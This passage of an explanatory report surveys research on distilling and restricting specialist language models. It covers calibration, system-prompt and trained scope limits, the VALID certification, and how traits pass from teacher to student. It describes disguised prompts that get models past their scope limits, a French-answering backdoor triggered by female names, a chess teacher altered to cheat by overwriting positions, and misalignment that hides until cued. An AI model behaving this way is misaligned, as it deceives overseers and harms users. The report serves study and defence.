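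The repair worked much less well here. Zhang and colleagues say it teaches models a general skill of judging their own uncertainty, and they cite Qwen3-8B's results on science after training on tool use. In the other three tests, the repaired models were still overconfident by more than 30 points.

Even in their favoured example, the repaired model was less confident overall, but its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Right answers received higher confidence than wrong ones in 34.8% of pairs after the repair, compared with 35.3% after ordinary SDFT. A hospital shouldn't assume that a specialist model calibrated on clinical questions will also be calibrated on legal ones.

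Further training on the new task can help. When Qwen3-8B trained on tool use and then on science, its calibration error on science was 0.126 with the repair and 0.513 without it. But when Olmo-3-7B trained on science and then on tool use, the repaired version was about 25 points underconfident on tool use and had almost the same calibration error as the ordinary version.

Zhang and colleagues call the ordinary method's failure in these tests "calibration forgetting", but they tested each model only on the task it had learned most recently. So the results don't show whether a specialist that learns a second subject stays calibrated on its first.

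### Calibrating the teacher first

Developers can also correct the teacher's confidence before distillation. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, using classifiers rather than models that write text. The teacher had 12 layers and the students had four or six. In one task, the models sorted bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request.

The researchers first fine-tuned the teacher with a reward for spreading its probability more widely when it was wrong or unsure. They left it free to be confident on easy examples. They then corrected its remaining mistakes before passing its probabilities to the student. When the teacher's top choice was wrong, the software moved this much probability from it to the correct label:

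$$\delta = \min\big\{0.5\,p_w,\; 0.7\,(p_w-p_y)\big\}$$

Here $p_w$ is the probability of the wrong top choice and $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. Suppose a customer has lost a card, but the teacher gives 80% to "card not working" and 10% to "lost card". The two limits are 40 and 49 percentage points, so the software moves 40 points from the wrong label to the correct one. The student's target becomes 40% for "card not working" and 50% for "lost card". The other probabilities don't change, so the student can still learn from them which requests resemble each other.

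On the banking messages, the resulting student's mean confidence in its wrong answers was about 28%, compared with 75% to 86% for three earlier distillation methods. The student was also usually more confident in its right answers, which is necessary for low confidence to help identify mistakes. When Kim and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones, the student was more confident in the right answer about 92% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 83% for ordinary distillation.

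The benefit was smaller when there were few categories. On news articles with four categories, the student's mean confidence in its mistakes was still 80%, slightly higher than the 79% of one earlier method. With so few alternatives, the teacher had little useful uncertainty to pass on.

The adjusted teacher was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one, but it produced better students. With both changes, the four-layer students averaged 92.5% accuracy across five tasks, up from about 88% with ordinary distillation.

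Kim and colleagues also tested the students on questions entirely outside their domain. They trained the students on the banking messages, then gave them requests from other collections that the students' labels were not meant to cover. The right response was to reject these requests, whereas Zhang and colleagues' chemistry questions had correct answers that the tool-use models could sometimes find. Low confidence was the only available sign that a request should be rejected.

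Suppose an operator sets the confidence threshold so that the classifier accepts 95% of genuine banking messages. The student distilled from the calibrated teacher would also accept 24% of requests from a collection called CLINC150, compared with 30% for the next-best method and 70% for the worst. On another collection, MASSIVE, it would accept 20%, compared with 30% for the next-best method.

Better distillation can therefore make a small model's confidence more useful for detecting unrelated requests. The experiment compared distillation methods, not specialists with generalists, so it doesn't show that narrowness helped. With this threshold, a bank that received 1,000 genuine messages and 100 unrelated requests like those in CLINC150 would turn away about 50 of the genuine messages and accept about 24 of the unrelated requests.

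## Whether a specialist can be kept to its domain

A confidence threshold like the bank's keeps out unrelated requests only if the model assigns them lower confidence. An operator can also restrict a model to its domain more directly, by stating the limits in its instructions, training it to refuse other requests, or having separate software check its replies. Operators can use these methods on general models too, and researchers have mostly tested them there.

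### Instructions in the system prompt

The easiest way to restrict a model to one domain is with a system prompt, text the operator places before every conversation. A hospital might write, "You help patients book appointments. Politely decline anything else." In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models follow such instructions. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including ones for bank customers, medical appointments and human resources. Each prompt described the assistant's role, what it could and couldn't help with, and how to decline, with example replies and rules for resisting users who tried to override it.

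Each assistant received 50 questions within its domain and 3,351 outside it. The off-topic questions came from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the researchers used each one in its original, plain form and in a disguised form. Another language model wrote the disguised form by rewording the question so that it seemed to belong to the assistant's domain but still asked for the same information. For example, the appointments assistant might get a physics question that mentions a patient.

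The researchers tested 20 models with downloadable weights and six that companies offer only as a service. This table shows some of the results in English.

| Model | In-domain questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.6% | 18.5% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.5% | 99.0% | 46.0% |
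| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The 12 downloadable models in the main comparison answered an average of 88% of in-domain questions. They refused 70% of the plain off-topic questions but only 26% of the disguised ones. Mistral refused disguised questions most often, but it also refused more than a quarter of in-domain questions.

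Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, so a system prompt may be enough to keep a strong model in its domain with ordinary users. It is less reliable against users determined to get around it. Lei and colleagues changed a question further and got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question outside their assigned domains.

Specialists are usually small, and the smallest models did worst. Qwen3-1.7B and the 0.6-billion-parameter version refused less than 40% of plain off-topic questions and less than 3% of disguised ones. But larger models didn't always do better, since Qwen3-8B refused more disguised questions than the 235-billion-parameter version.

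Lei and colleagues tested seven Qwen3 models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning reduced the average refusal rate for plain questions from 70% to 50%. For disguised questions, it raised the average from 17% to 23%, almost entirely because two models refused far more often. These figures support only part of their conclusion that reasoning makes models more vulnerable, especially to disguised questions.

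A model that has answered one off-topic question can also become more likely to answer another. In a test of the human resources assistant, each model first answered a disguised question it should have refused, then received another off-topic question in the same conversation. Llama-3.3-70B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. Mistral still refused nearly all the plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. An operator could therefore limit further off-topic answers by starting a new conversation after a suspicious request.

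The off-topic questions were harmless exam questions, so these tests measure whether an assistant obeys its limits but not whether it would do harm. A bank's assistant would do little damage by explaining some physics. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that can't obey such a simple limit shouldn't be trusted with more complicated policies. That is plausible, but the refusal rates alone don't show how often an assistant would break a more important rule.

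### Reminding the model of its instructions

Lei and colleagues also tried adding a short reminder after each user's question, telling the model to return to its system prompt before replying. The extra text requires no training. These were the results in English:

| Model | In-domain answered, before | In-domain answered, after | Disguised refused, before | Disguised refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
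| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 4.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 84.6% | 86.2% | 24.0% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.2% | 63.4% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 56.6% | 37.3% | 93.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 73.7% | 37.1% | 18.2% | 69.3% |

The reminder greatly improved the first two models with almost no downside. The last two got better at refusing off-topic questions partly because they refused more questions of every kind. In Hindi, the share of in-domain questions that Mistral answered fell from 67% to 19%.

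A second method was to tell the model to restate the question in its simplest form before answering, which tends to remove the disguise. This raised the refusal rate for disguised questions from 28% to 75% for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, but only from 4% to 37% for Llama-3.3-70B. With Gemma-3-27B, it lowered the refusal rate for plain questions from 94% to 64%. An operator should therefore test a reminder on its own model, in each language its users speak, and include plenty of questions the assistant ought to answer.

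### Training the model to refuse

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared system prompting, which leaves a model's weights unchanged, with several kinds of training. They worked mainly with general models of seven or eight billion parameters, on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, summarising news and continuing a story. In each experiment they treated some tasks as relevant and others as irrelevant, and usually trained on 2,048 examples of each.

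The trained models then received relevant requests, irrelevant requests of kinds included in their training, and irrelevant requests of new kinds. The new kinds are the hardest part of the test and the closest to real use, because developers can't anticipate everything users will ask.

In supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model to give good answers to relevant requests and to reply "I cannot answer that" to the rest. Circuit breakers, which O'Brien and colleagues added to their filtered models as an extra safeguard, work on the model's internal activity instead of its words. In simplified form, the training reduces this loss:

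$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\lVert h_a - h_a' \rVert^2 + \beta\,\max\{0,\ \cos(h_r, h_r')\}$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal activity at certain layers before training, written as a list of numbers, and $h'$ is its activity after training. The subscript $a$ marks relevant requests, which the model should accept, and $r$ marks irrelevant ones, which it should reject. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change during training. The first term penalises any change in how the model processes relevant requests. In the second term, the cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activity on irrelevant requests away from its original direction, until the later layers can't use it to write a sensible answer.

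The result often differs from a normal refusal. When Yunis and colleagues asked one of these models for a letter to its younger self, it produced "words TV, words TV" and then repeated "TV". Software can recognise such repetition and show the user a standard message instead. The researchers' detector, which looked for repeated patterns and words such as "cannot", missed one rejection in a sample of 90 replies.

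### How much variety the training needs

When a model had a single relevant task, supervised fine-tuning worked best if the irrelevant examples covered several kinds of task. If the examples varied little, the model tended to learn to refuse only the kinds it had seen, and circuit breakers did better. Fine-tuning first and then applying circuit breakers often kept the advantages of both.

Supervised fine-tuning did worse when the model had several relevant tasks. In one experiment, Mistral-7B had to accept mathematics and programming tasks, and its training included six kinds of irrelevant task. The table gives average refusal rates. The probe here uses the model's internal activity to decide whether to accept a request.

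| Method | Relevant requests | Irrelevant, kinds seen in training | Irrelevant, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 26% | 100% | 64% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% |

Even when trained on six kinds of irrelevant task, the fine-tuned model answered about half the irrelevant requests of new kinds. In the reverse experiment, with six kinds of relevant task and two kinds of irrelevant task, it refused 28% of irrelevant requests of new kinds, compared with 42% for the system prompt alone. Circuit breakers refused 79% and the probe 91%, though the probe also rejected 19% of relevant requests. These averages cover only a few kinds of task, and results varied widely between them.

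Fine-tuning also taught the model to do the relevant tasks better, whereas circuit breakers preserve its existing behaviour on relevant requests, including its mistakes. The model that, with a system prompt, wrongly refused 16% of mathematics and programming requests still did so after circuit-breaker training. Circuit breakers were also hard to set up, because small changes in the number of training steps could change the results greatly. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied examples are scarce.

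Several methods the researchers tested worked with as few as 128 training examples. They could also scope a model quite finely, for instance to summarising news but not other texts, so a hospital might be able to limit an assistant to cardiology. But scoping generally worked better on larger models, and the probe did badly on the smaller Llama models, which had one billion and three billion parameters. DiagnosticSLM, the car-repair model, also has three billion.

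Alpaca's general examples gave DiagnosticSLM's developers a varied set of requests outside its domain, and they could have paired some of these with refusals. The wording would matter. If a mechanic gets battery acid in their eye, "Get medical help now" is a better reply than "I cannot answer that" because it directs them to help without the model giving first aid advice.

Yunis and colleagues also tested prompts written to get around the limits. The system prompt and supervised fine-tuning did poorly. Circuit breakers and the probe did better, but no method came close to stopping every attempt. The researchers compared each model's internal activity before and after training and found a possible reason. Fine-tuning had changed the activity only near the end of the user's text, while circuit breakers had changed it throughout, which may leave fewer ways around the training.

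Other researchers are working on checks that resemble the probe. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) investigates whether a model's internal activity reliably shows when a request is out of scope. One motive is that operators may lack labelled examples of off-topic requests or be unable to fine-tune the model.

### A check by a second model

Training can make off-topic replies rarer, but it doesn't guarantee how a model will respond to untested prompts. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called VALID that sets a mathematical limit on off-topic replies for every possible prompt.

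VALID combines two models. The first, $L$, is a capable general model, perhaps one that a hospital has adapted to answer medical questions. The second, $G$, is a much smaller guide that developers train from random weights, using only text from the domain. Unlike most specialists, the guide is narrow in both training and ability. It doesn't need to answer questions well, because VALID uses it only to calculate how likely a piece of text is.

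When a user sends a prompt, $L$ writes a complete reply. VALID then compares the probability that $L$ would write this reply to this prompt with the probability that $G$ would write the same text without seeing any prompt. If the first probability is too much higher, the text is probably from outside the domain, and VALID discards it. $L$ can then try again, up to a fixed limit of $T$ attempts. If every attempt fails, the user receives a message that the system has abstained.

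VALID accepts a reply only if it passes this test:

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reply and $N$ is the reply's length in tokens. The operator chooses $k$, the allowance per token, measured in bits. One bit is a factor of two, so with $k=2$, $L$'s probability can be up to four times $G$'s per token on average. The total allowance grows with length because the differences between the models multiply from token to token. With a fixed allowance, VALID would reject many medical answers just because they were long.

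### Why the prompt drops out of the bound

Let $M$ be the whole system, including the check. Emde and colleagues prove that for every prompt $x$:

$$M(y\mid x) \le 2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(y)$$

The proof starts from the test that $y$ must pass before VALID can output it, which rearranges to $L(y\mid x) \le 2^{kN}G(y)$. The chance that $L$ writes $y$ and VALID accepts it is therefore at most $2^{kN}G(y)$ on any single attempt, and at most $T$ times that over $T$ attempts.

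The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side because the guide, $G$, doesn't take it as input. A user can reword a prompt to make $L$ more likely to write a forbidden reply, but the probability that $G$ gives to that reply stays the same. If the new prompt raises $L$'s probability above the allowance, VALID discards the reply. An attacker can therefore get a given off-topic reply through only with a prompt that makes $L$ unlikely to write it.

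Suppose the hospital sets $k=2$ and $T=1$, and $L$ writes one of two ten-token replies. $L$ gives each token in either reply a probability of 0.1. The first reply gives advice on tax fraud, and $G$ gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.01. The second is a medical answer, and $G$ gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.05.

| | Off-topic reply | Medical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under $L$ | $0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$ | $0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$ |
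| Probability under $G$ | $0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$ | $0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}$ |
| Allowance, $2^{kN}$ | $2^{20} \approx 10^{6}$ | $2^{20} \approx 10^{6}$ |
| Bound on the system | about $10^{-14}$ | about $10^{-7}$ |
| Result | Rejected | Accepted |

$L$ is ten billion times more likely than $G$ to write the off-topic reply, and VALID allows a ratio of only about a million, so it rejects the reply. Another prompt might get the same words accepted, but the system's probability of producing them is at most about $10^{-14}$ for any prompt. With the original prompt, $L$ alone would produce them with probability $10^{-10}$, which is 10,000 times higher. The medical reply's bound is above its probability under $L$, so the check doesn't reject it.

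These numbers are less impressive than they look, because there are so many ways to say the same thing that any exact wording is improbable. Even the acceptable medical reply had a probability of only $10^{-10}$, and at the same rate per token, a 100-token reply would have a probability of $10^{-100}$. The ratio between the bound and $L$'s own probability is therefore more informative than the bound alone.

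### Tests on Shakespeare, news and medicine

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains. In each, they trained the guide from scratch and gave the system text from inside and outside the domain.

| Domain | General model | Guide's parameters | Off-topic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B | 33.7 million | Film reviews, an old Bible text and other collections |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B | 109.3 million | Articles on other subjects, and the texts used for Shakespeare |
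| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Answers to general questions, such as geography |

With the allowance set so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of in-domain texts, 95% of off-topic texts had a bound below $10^{-10}$ in all three domains. In the medical test, the bound for the typical off-topic text was about $10^{24}$ times lower than $L$'s own probability, and it was at least a million times lower for 99% of off-topic texts. The typical ratio was even greater for Shakespeare and news. With the allowance that best separated in-domain from off-topic texts in the medical test, VALID rejected 99% of the off-topic texts and only 1% of the in-domain texts.

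Those texts came from existing datasets. VALID did less well when Llama wrote the medical and off-topic replies, as it would in use. With the allowance again set to reject 10% of medical replies, at least a tenth of the off-topic replies had a bound at least 100 million times $L$'s probability. With a single attempt, VALID accepts every reply whose bound is above that probability, so all of these would have reached the user. To get that share below about a tenth, the operator would have to let VALID wrongly reject 20% of medical replies.

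Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the number of medical replies that VALID wrongly rejected, while making the bound only five times higher. The extra attempts take computing time, and they are useless if the software always picks $L$'s most likely token, because $L$ would then write the same reply every time.

An operator may prefer to choose an acceptable limit first and then measure how many good answers VALID rejects. With a limit of $10^{-5}$ on every off-topic reply in the test set, VALID wrongly rejected 15% of medical answers. The researchers also tried the check on PubMedQA, a test based on medical research papers, and counted a question as correct only if Llama chose the right option and VALID accepted the reference answer. Llama scored 73.4% without the check, 66.7% with a limit of $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% with a limit of $10^{-10}$.

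The results were much worse on the medical questions from MMLU. The score was 37.1% with a limit of 1, which guarantees nothing because no probability can be higher, and 14.1% with a limit of $10^{-10}$. The guide had been trained on PubMedQA, so exam answers written in a different style looked partly off-topic. Emde and colleagues think training it on similar questions would help, but haven't tried this. A hospital would face the same problem if it trained a guide on research papers and then used it to check replies to patients, who need simpler language.

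### Why the guide can't replace the general model

If a small model trained only on medical text is so hard to lead off-topic, a hospital might consider using it alone. Emde and colleagues tested a small specialist on its own with an artificial task, sorting lists of numbers. They trained one small model only on sorting, and a larger one on sorting and several related tasks. The small model produced correct sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the larger one. The two models differed in both size and breadth of training, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference.

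VALID uses the small model's narrowness without relying on that model for answers. But a guide can be too small. In the medical test, a guide with 27 million parameters gave clearly weaker bounds than guides with 60 million and 184 million. The guide also needs enough domain text to train on. The medical guide learned from about 200,000 questions and answers. A large health service might be able to collect that many, but a university with 500 examples about its regulations could not.

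Like other filters, VALID does not remove any abilities from $L$, so it does not protect against someone who runs a copy of the model without the check.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies to one exact reply at a time. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about $10^{-9}$ for a hypothetical operator that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic reply a year. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so a specific reply at that limit would appear about once every three years. But the same advice on tax fraud can be worded in many ways. If 1,000 versions were each at the limit, the system could produce one of them up to 315 times a year. Adding up the bounds for every possible off-topic reply would give a true overall limit, but there are far too many replies to list.

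The operator also can't check the limit for replies it doesn't have. In the tests, "every off-topic reply" meant every one in a particular dataset. The limit could be higher for subjects missing from that dataset, particularly those that share the domain's vocabulary. For instance, advice on poisoning someone might use many of the same words as advice on avoiding an overdose.

The guide doesn't take the prompt as input, so it also can't use the prompt to identify what a reply refers to. Emde and colleagues describe a tax assistant that answers "How often is a tax report due?" with "Once a year." The same answer would pass the check if a user asked how often to shower. They suggest training $L$ to repeat the subject in its answer, so that the reply mentions showers and the guide can detect that it is off-topic.

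### Staying on topic and being right

Suppose a father asks for his daughter's paracetamol dose, and the medical assistant tells him to give her 3,000 mg instead of 300 mg. The reply is still about medicine and contains almost the same words as the right answer. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a small guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and it would probably have as much trouble detecting an extra zero. The system prompt and the refusal training would also correctly let the question through, because the assistant is meant to answer such questions.

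Looking up documents doesn't necessarily solve this. *ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that seem to match a document but that the document can't answer. In one example, the document is a news article about the American football player Justin Jefferson, and the question is how his catching ability influenced the Minnesota Vikings' decision to draft him in 2020 despite his lack of speed. The article never discusses this, but a model can easily use the details it does have to write a convincing answer that stays entirely on the subject of football.

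Peng and colleagues built a large set of such questions from 2,000 news articles. They had a language model list the claims in each article, then hid some of the claims and asked the model to guess what was missing. They kept the guesses that the article didn't support and had the model turn them into questions. They also generated questions that the articles answered. When people checked a sample of 216 questions, about 95% of the labels were right. The researchers used news published after most of the tested models' training data ended, so that the models would have to rely on the article.

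A hospital could make a similar test from its own guidelines. It might give the assistant a document with only the adult dose of a drug and ask for the child's dose. The assistant should reply that the document doesn't include it. A scope check can't enforce this, because an invented dose is as much a medical answer as the correct one.

To catch the 3,000 mg answer, the hospital needs to check the content of the reply. Software could compare the dose with a table of safe limits by patient weight, which is practical because doses are numbers and the limits are known. For answers with no such table, the hospital would have to rely on staff or on the model's confidence, which may be high after distillation even when the answer is wrong.

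## Whether the teacher's faults and safeguards carry over

A student can inherit its teacher's overconfidence. It can also inherit preferences and habits unrelated to its subject, sometimes from training text that contains no visible trace of them. A student may also lose safeguards and answer more dangerous requests after distillation than before, even if its teacher refused nearly all of them.

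### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can pick up its teacher's trait from unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published their work in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers give the teacher an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats", then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a student on the resulting sequences, which never mention cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "cat".

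The effect can be strong. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers told Qwen2.5-7B to love cats and had it write a million number sequences. A student that started as the same model and was trained on those sequences named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, meaning models that give harmful, dishonest or hostile answers. The students became misaligned after training on numbers, computer code or written reasoning.

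### Why a shared starting model matters

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises a mathematical explanation by Cloud and colleagues. If the teacher and student start with the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction that agrees with the teacher's own changes, whatever the outputs are about.

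In a toy model with two weights, the output is three times the first weight plus the second. If learning to prefer owls raised the teacher's first weight by 0.2 and lowered its second by 0.1, the teacher's output would be 0.5 higher than that of a student with the original weights. Training the student to match the teacher adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so a small step might raise the first by 0.075 and the second by 0.025. The second weight would move away from the teacher's, but the student would still be closer to the teacher overall.

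The same reasoning works for a large network if the changes are small and the loss is the squared difference between the outputs. Let $\Delta$ be the list of changes to the teacher's weights, and let $J$ record how much each weight affects each output. The student's step is proportional to $J^\top J\Delta$, and its agreement with the teacher's changes is:

$$\Delta^\top\big(J^\top J\,\Delta\big) = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

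A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's changes overall. This argument fails if the student and teacher start with different weights, because most of the difference between their outputs then has nothing to do with owls. The argument also covers only the direction of small steps, so it can't be used to predict how strong the student's preference will be.

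### Tests with different starting models

Early evidence suggested that a shared starting model was essential for transfer. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) also found none in *Beyond Owls*, where they trained a Nemotron student on text from a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters. The student scored 9.8% on letter counting before this training and 9.5% after it. Direct training raised its score to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the skill.

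Tang and colleagues tested the condition more systematically on Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models. They fine-tuned teachers to favour particular animals, trained students on the teachers' number sequences, and compared these students with control students trained on numbers from ordinary models. The table shows how often a student gave its teacher's favoured animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the median increase in those runs.

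| Relationship between teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random weights before pretraining, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can therefore transfer through numbers even when the teacher and student start from different models, but the transfer is much weaker. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports a similar pattern in larger models. A Llama student trained on the same million sequences as the Qwen student named cats in only a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

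The difference was less clear when Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, even though the researchers had removed references to bears from the text. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more of the preference from the other model than from a teacher built on its own starting model.

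Some of this transfer was easier to explain than the transfer through numbers. The teacher gave animal words higher probabilities, and the student could learn from those probabilities even when no animal appeared in the text. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, almost nothing transferred from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one.

Most of Tang and colleagues' detailed experiments used small base models and simple preferences. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training on numbers, which made the students worse at ordinary language. A hospital would probably stop training before its model degraded that way, so it might see less transfer.

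### What this means for a small student

A hospital can reduce the risk of hidden transfer by choosing a student from a different model family than the teacher's. Hitachi's DiagnosticSLM has this protection because its student was a Llama model and its teachers were Gemma and GPT-4o. A student that starts from random weights, as in the experiments on distillation after unlearning, has it too. Even a smaller model from the teacher's family can't have the teacher's starting weights, because it has a different number of them.

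Students that start with some or all of the teacher's weights, as in self-distillation, are probably most at risk of inheriting its faults. A student made by pruning its teacher is also closely related to it, although Tang and colleagues didn't test one.

Specialist training text is mostly prose, which seems to carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites two earlier studies that suggest this, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer across models is possible when the training questions cover many subjects. Using a teacher from a different family therefore only partly protects a student that learns from thousands of medical answers.

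Cleaning the text is not a reliable fix either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal, but Askin and colleagues cite others in which paraphrased text still carried it. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a teacher's sequences with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived, and in OLMo, 5% to 36%.

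### Skills, triggers and cheating

A preference for cats is harmless in a medical assistant. *Beyond Owls* tested whether more consequential traits could pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. In all of these experiments except the Nemotron test, the teacher and student started from the same model.

The letter-counting teacher, for example, wrote ordinary answers to general questions, and the researchers removed anything about letters or spelling from them. A student trained on about 11,000 of the remaining answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters. When the researchers restricted training to one part of the network in both models, the student reached 59.8%.

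A student can inherit a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question included a female name, then trained students to match its probabilities on number sequences. The students answered in French on 23.5% of questions with the female names used to train the teacher, and never on questions with male names or no name. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger could easily miss the backdoor.

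The researchers also altered a teacher's internal activity so that it cheated in a computer chess environment, for instance by overwriting the position of the pieces. Students trained on number sequences from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from non-cheating teachers.

Students acquired the backdoor and the cheating this strongly when they trained on the teacher's probabilities. A student trained only on the numbers themselves also acquired the backdoor, but its dataset was 50 times larger, and it answered in French at most 17.0% of the time. A developer who can see only the teacher's text is therefore less exposed than one who distils from its probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as an existence proof and didn't test whether such traits spread in commercial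 distillation.

### When harmful training in one subject spreads

A specialist can also become misaligned from its own training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

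Bad advice has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers in any one subject caused broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. Subtle mistakes did slightly more damage than obvious ones. This is a concern for developers such as Hitachi, whose filters checked the subject of GPT-4o's answers but not their accuracy. But every answer in these datasets was deliberately wrong, whereas a capable teacher's occasional mistakes make up a much smaller share of a student's training data.

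Askin and colleagues studied where misalignment spreads. They wrote harmful and harmless answers for three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They fine-tuned models of 7 billion to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers for one subject and one task at a time, then tested the models on every combination of subject and task. They counted a response as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

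Misalignment depended more on the task than on the subject. A model trained to give harmful medical advice would tend to give harmful financial advice more often than harmful medical summaries. Training a specialist on only one subject therefore doesn't limit the damage from bad data to that subject. A scope filter would block the financial question as long as it worked.

### Misalignment that tests can miss

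Mixing ordinary examples into harmful training data seems to reduce misalignment. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, with ordinary chat making up half of each dataset. Of the six resulting models, only the Qwen model trained on financial advice was significantly misaligned, with a rate of 18%. The researchers credit the ordinary chat for the low rates in the other five.

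Such mixing may only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When the researchers changed the prompt "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

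The same pattern appeared with insecure code. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when an instruction asked for answers in the format of a computer program, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations didn't remove this hidden misalignment.

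Another remedy, inoculation prompting, trains the model on the harmful examples with an added instruction that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable in that setting. This also prevented misalignment on the standard questions, but giving the model the same instruction later, or a harmless one in a similar form, could bring it back. These later instructions had a weaker effect when the model had written the training answers itself or when the answers included written reasoning.

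This matters especially for specialists because their users constantly supply the cues. A cooking assistant trained on the fish recipes would get questions about fish every day. It could still pass a general safety test, so its developers would need test questions that closely resemble its training data.

Askin and colleagues are more optimistic about repairing a misaligned model. Fine-tuning on harmless answers usually reduced misalignment to almost zero, even when the answers covered a different subject and task. But they measured this on 240 varied questions that they hadn't designed to resemble the harmful examples. *Conditional misalignment* suggests that such a test might miss some of the remaining misalignment.

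A misaligned teacher can also pass its misalignment to the student. Askin and colleagues trained students on harmless questions with three methods, and misalignment transferred in all three. On-policy distillation transferred more of it than training on the teacher's answers did, even though the student wrote all the text itself. The teacher and student again shared a starting model. In this setting, developers therefore need to test the teacher as well as check the training text. An aligned teacher could also restore a misaligned student.

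### Distilling a teacher's refusals

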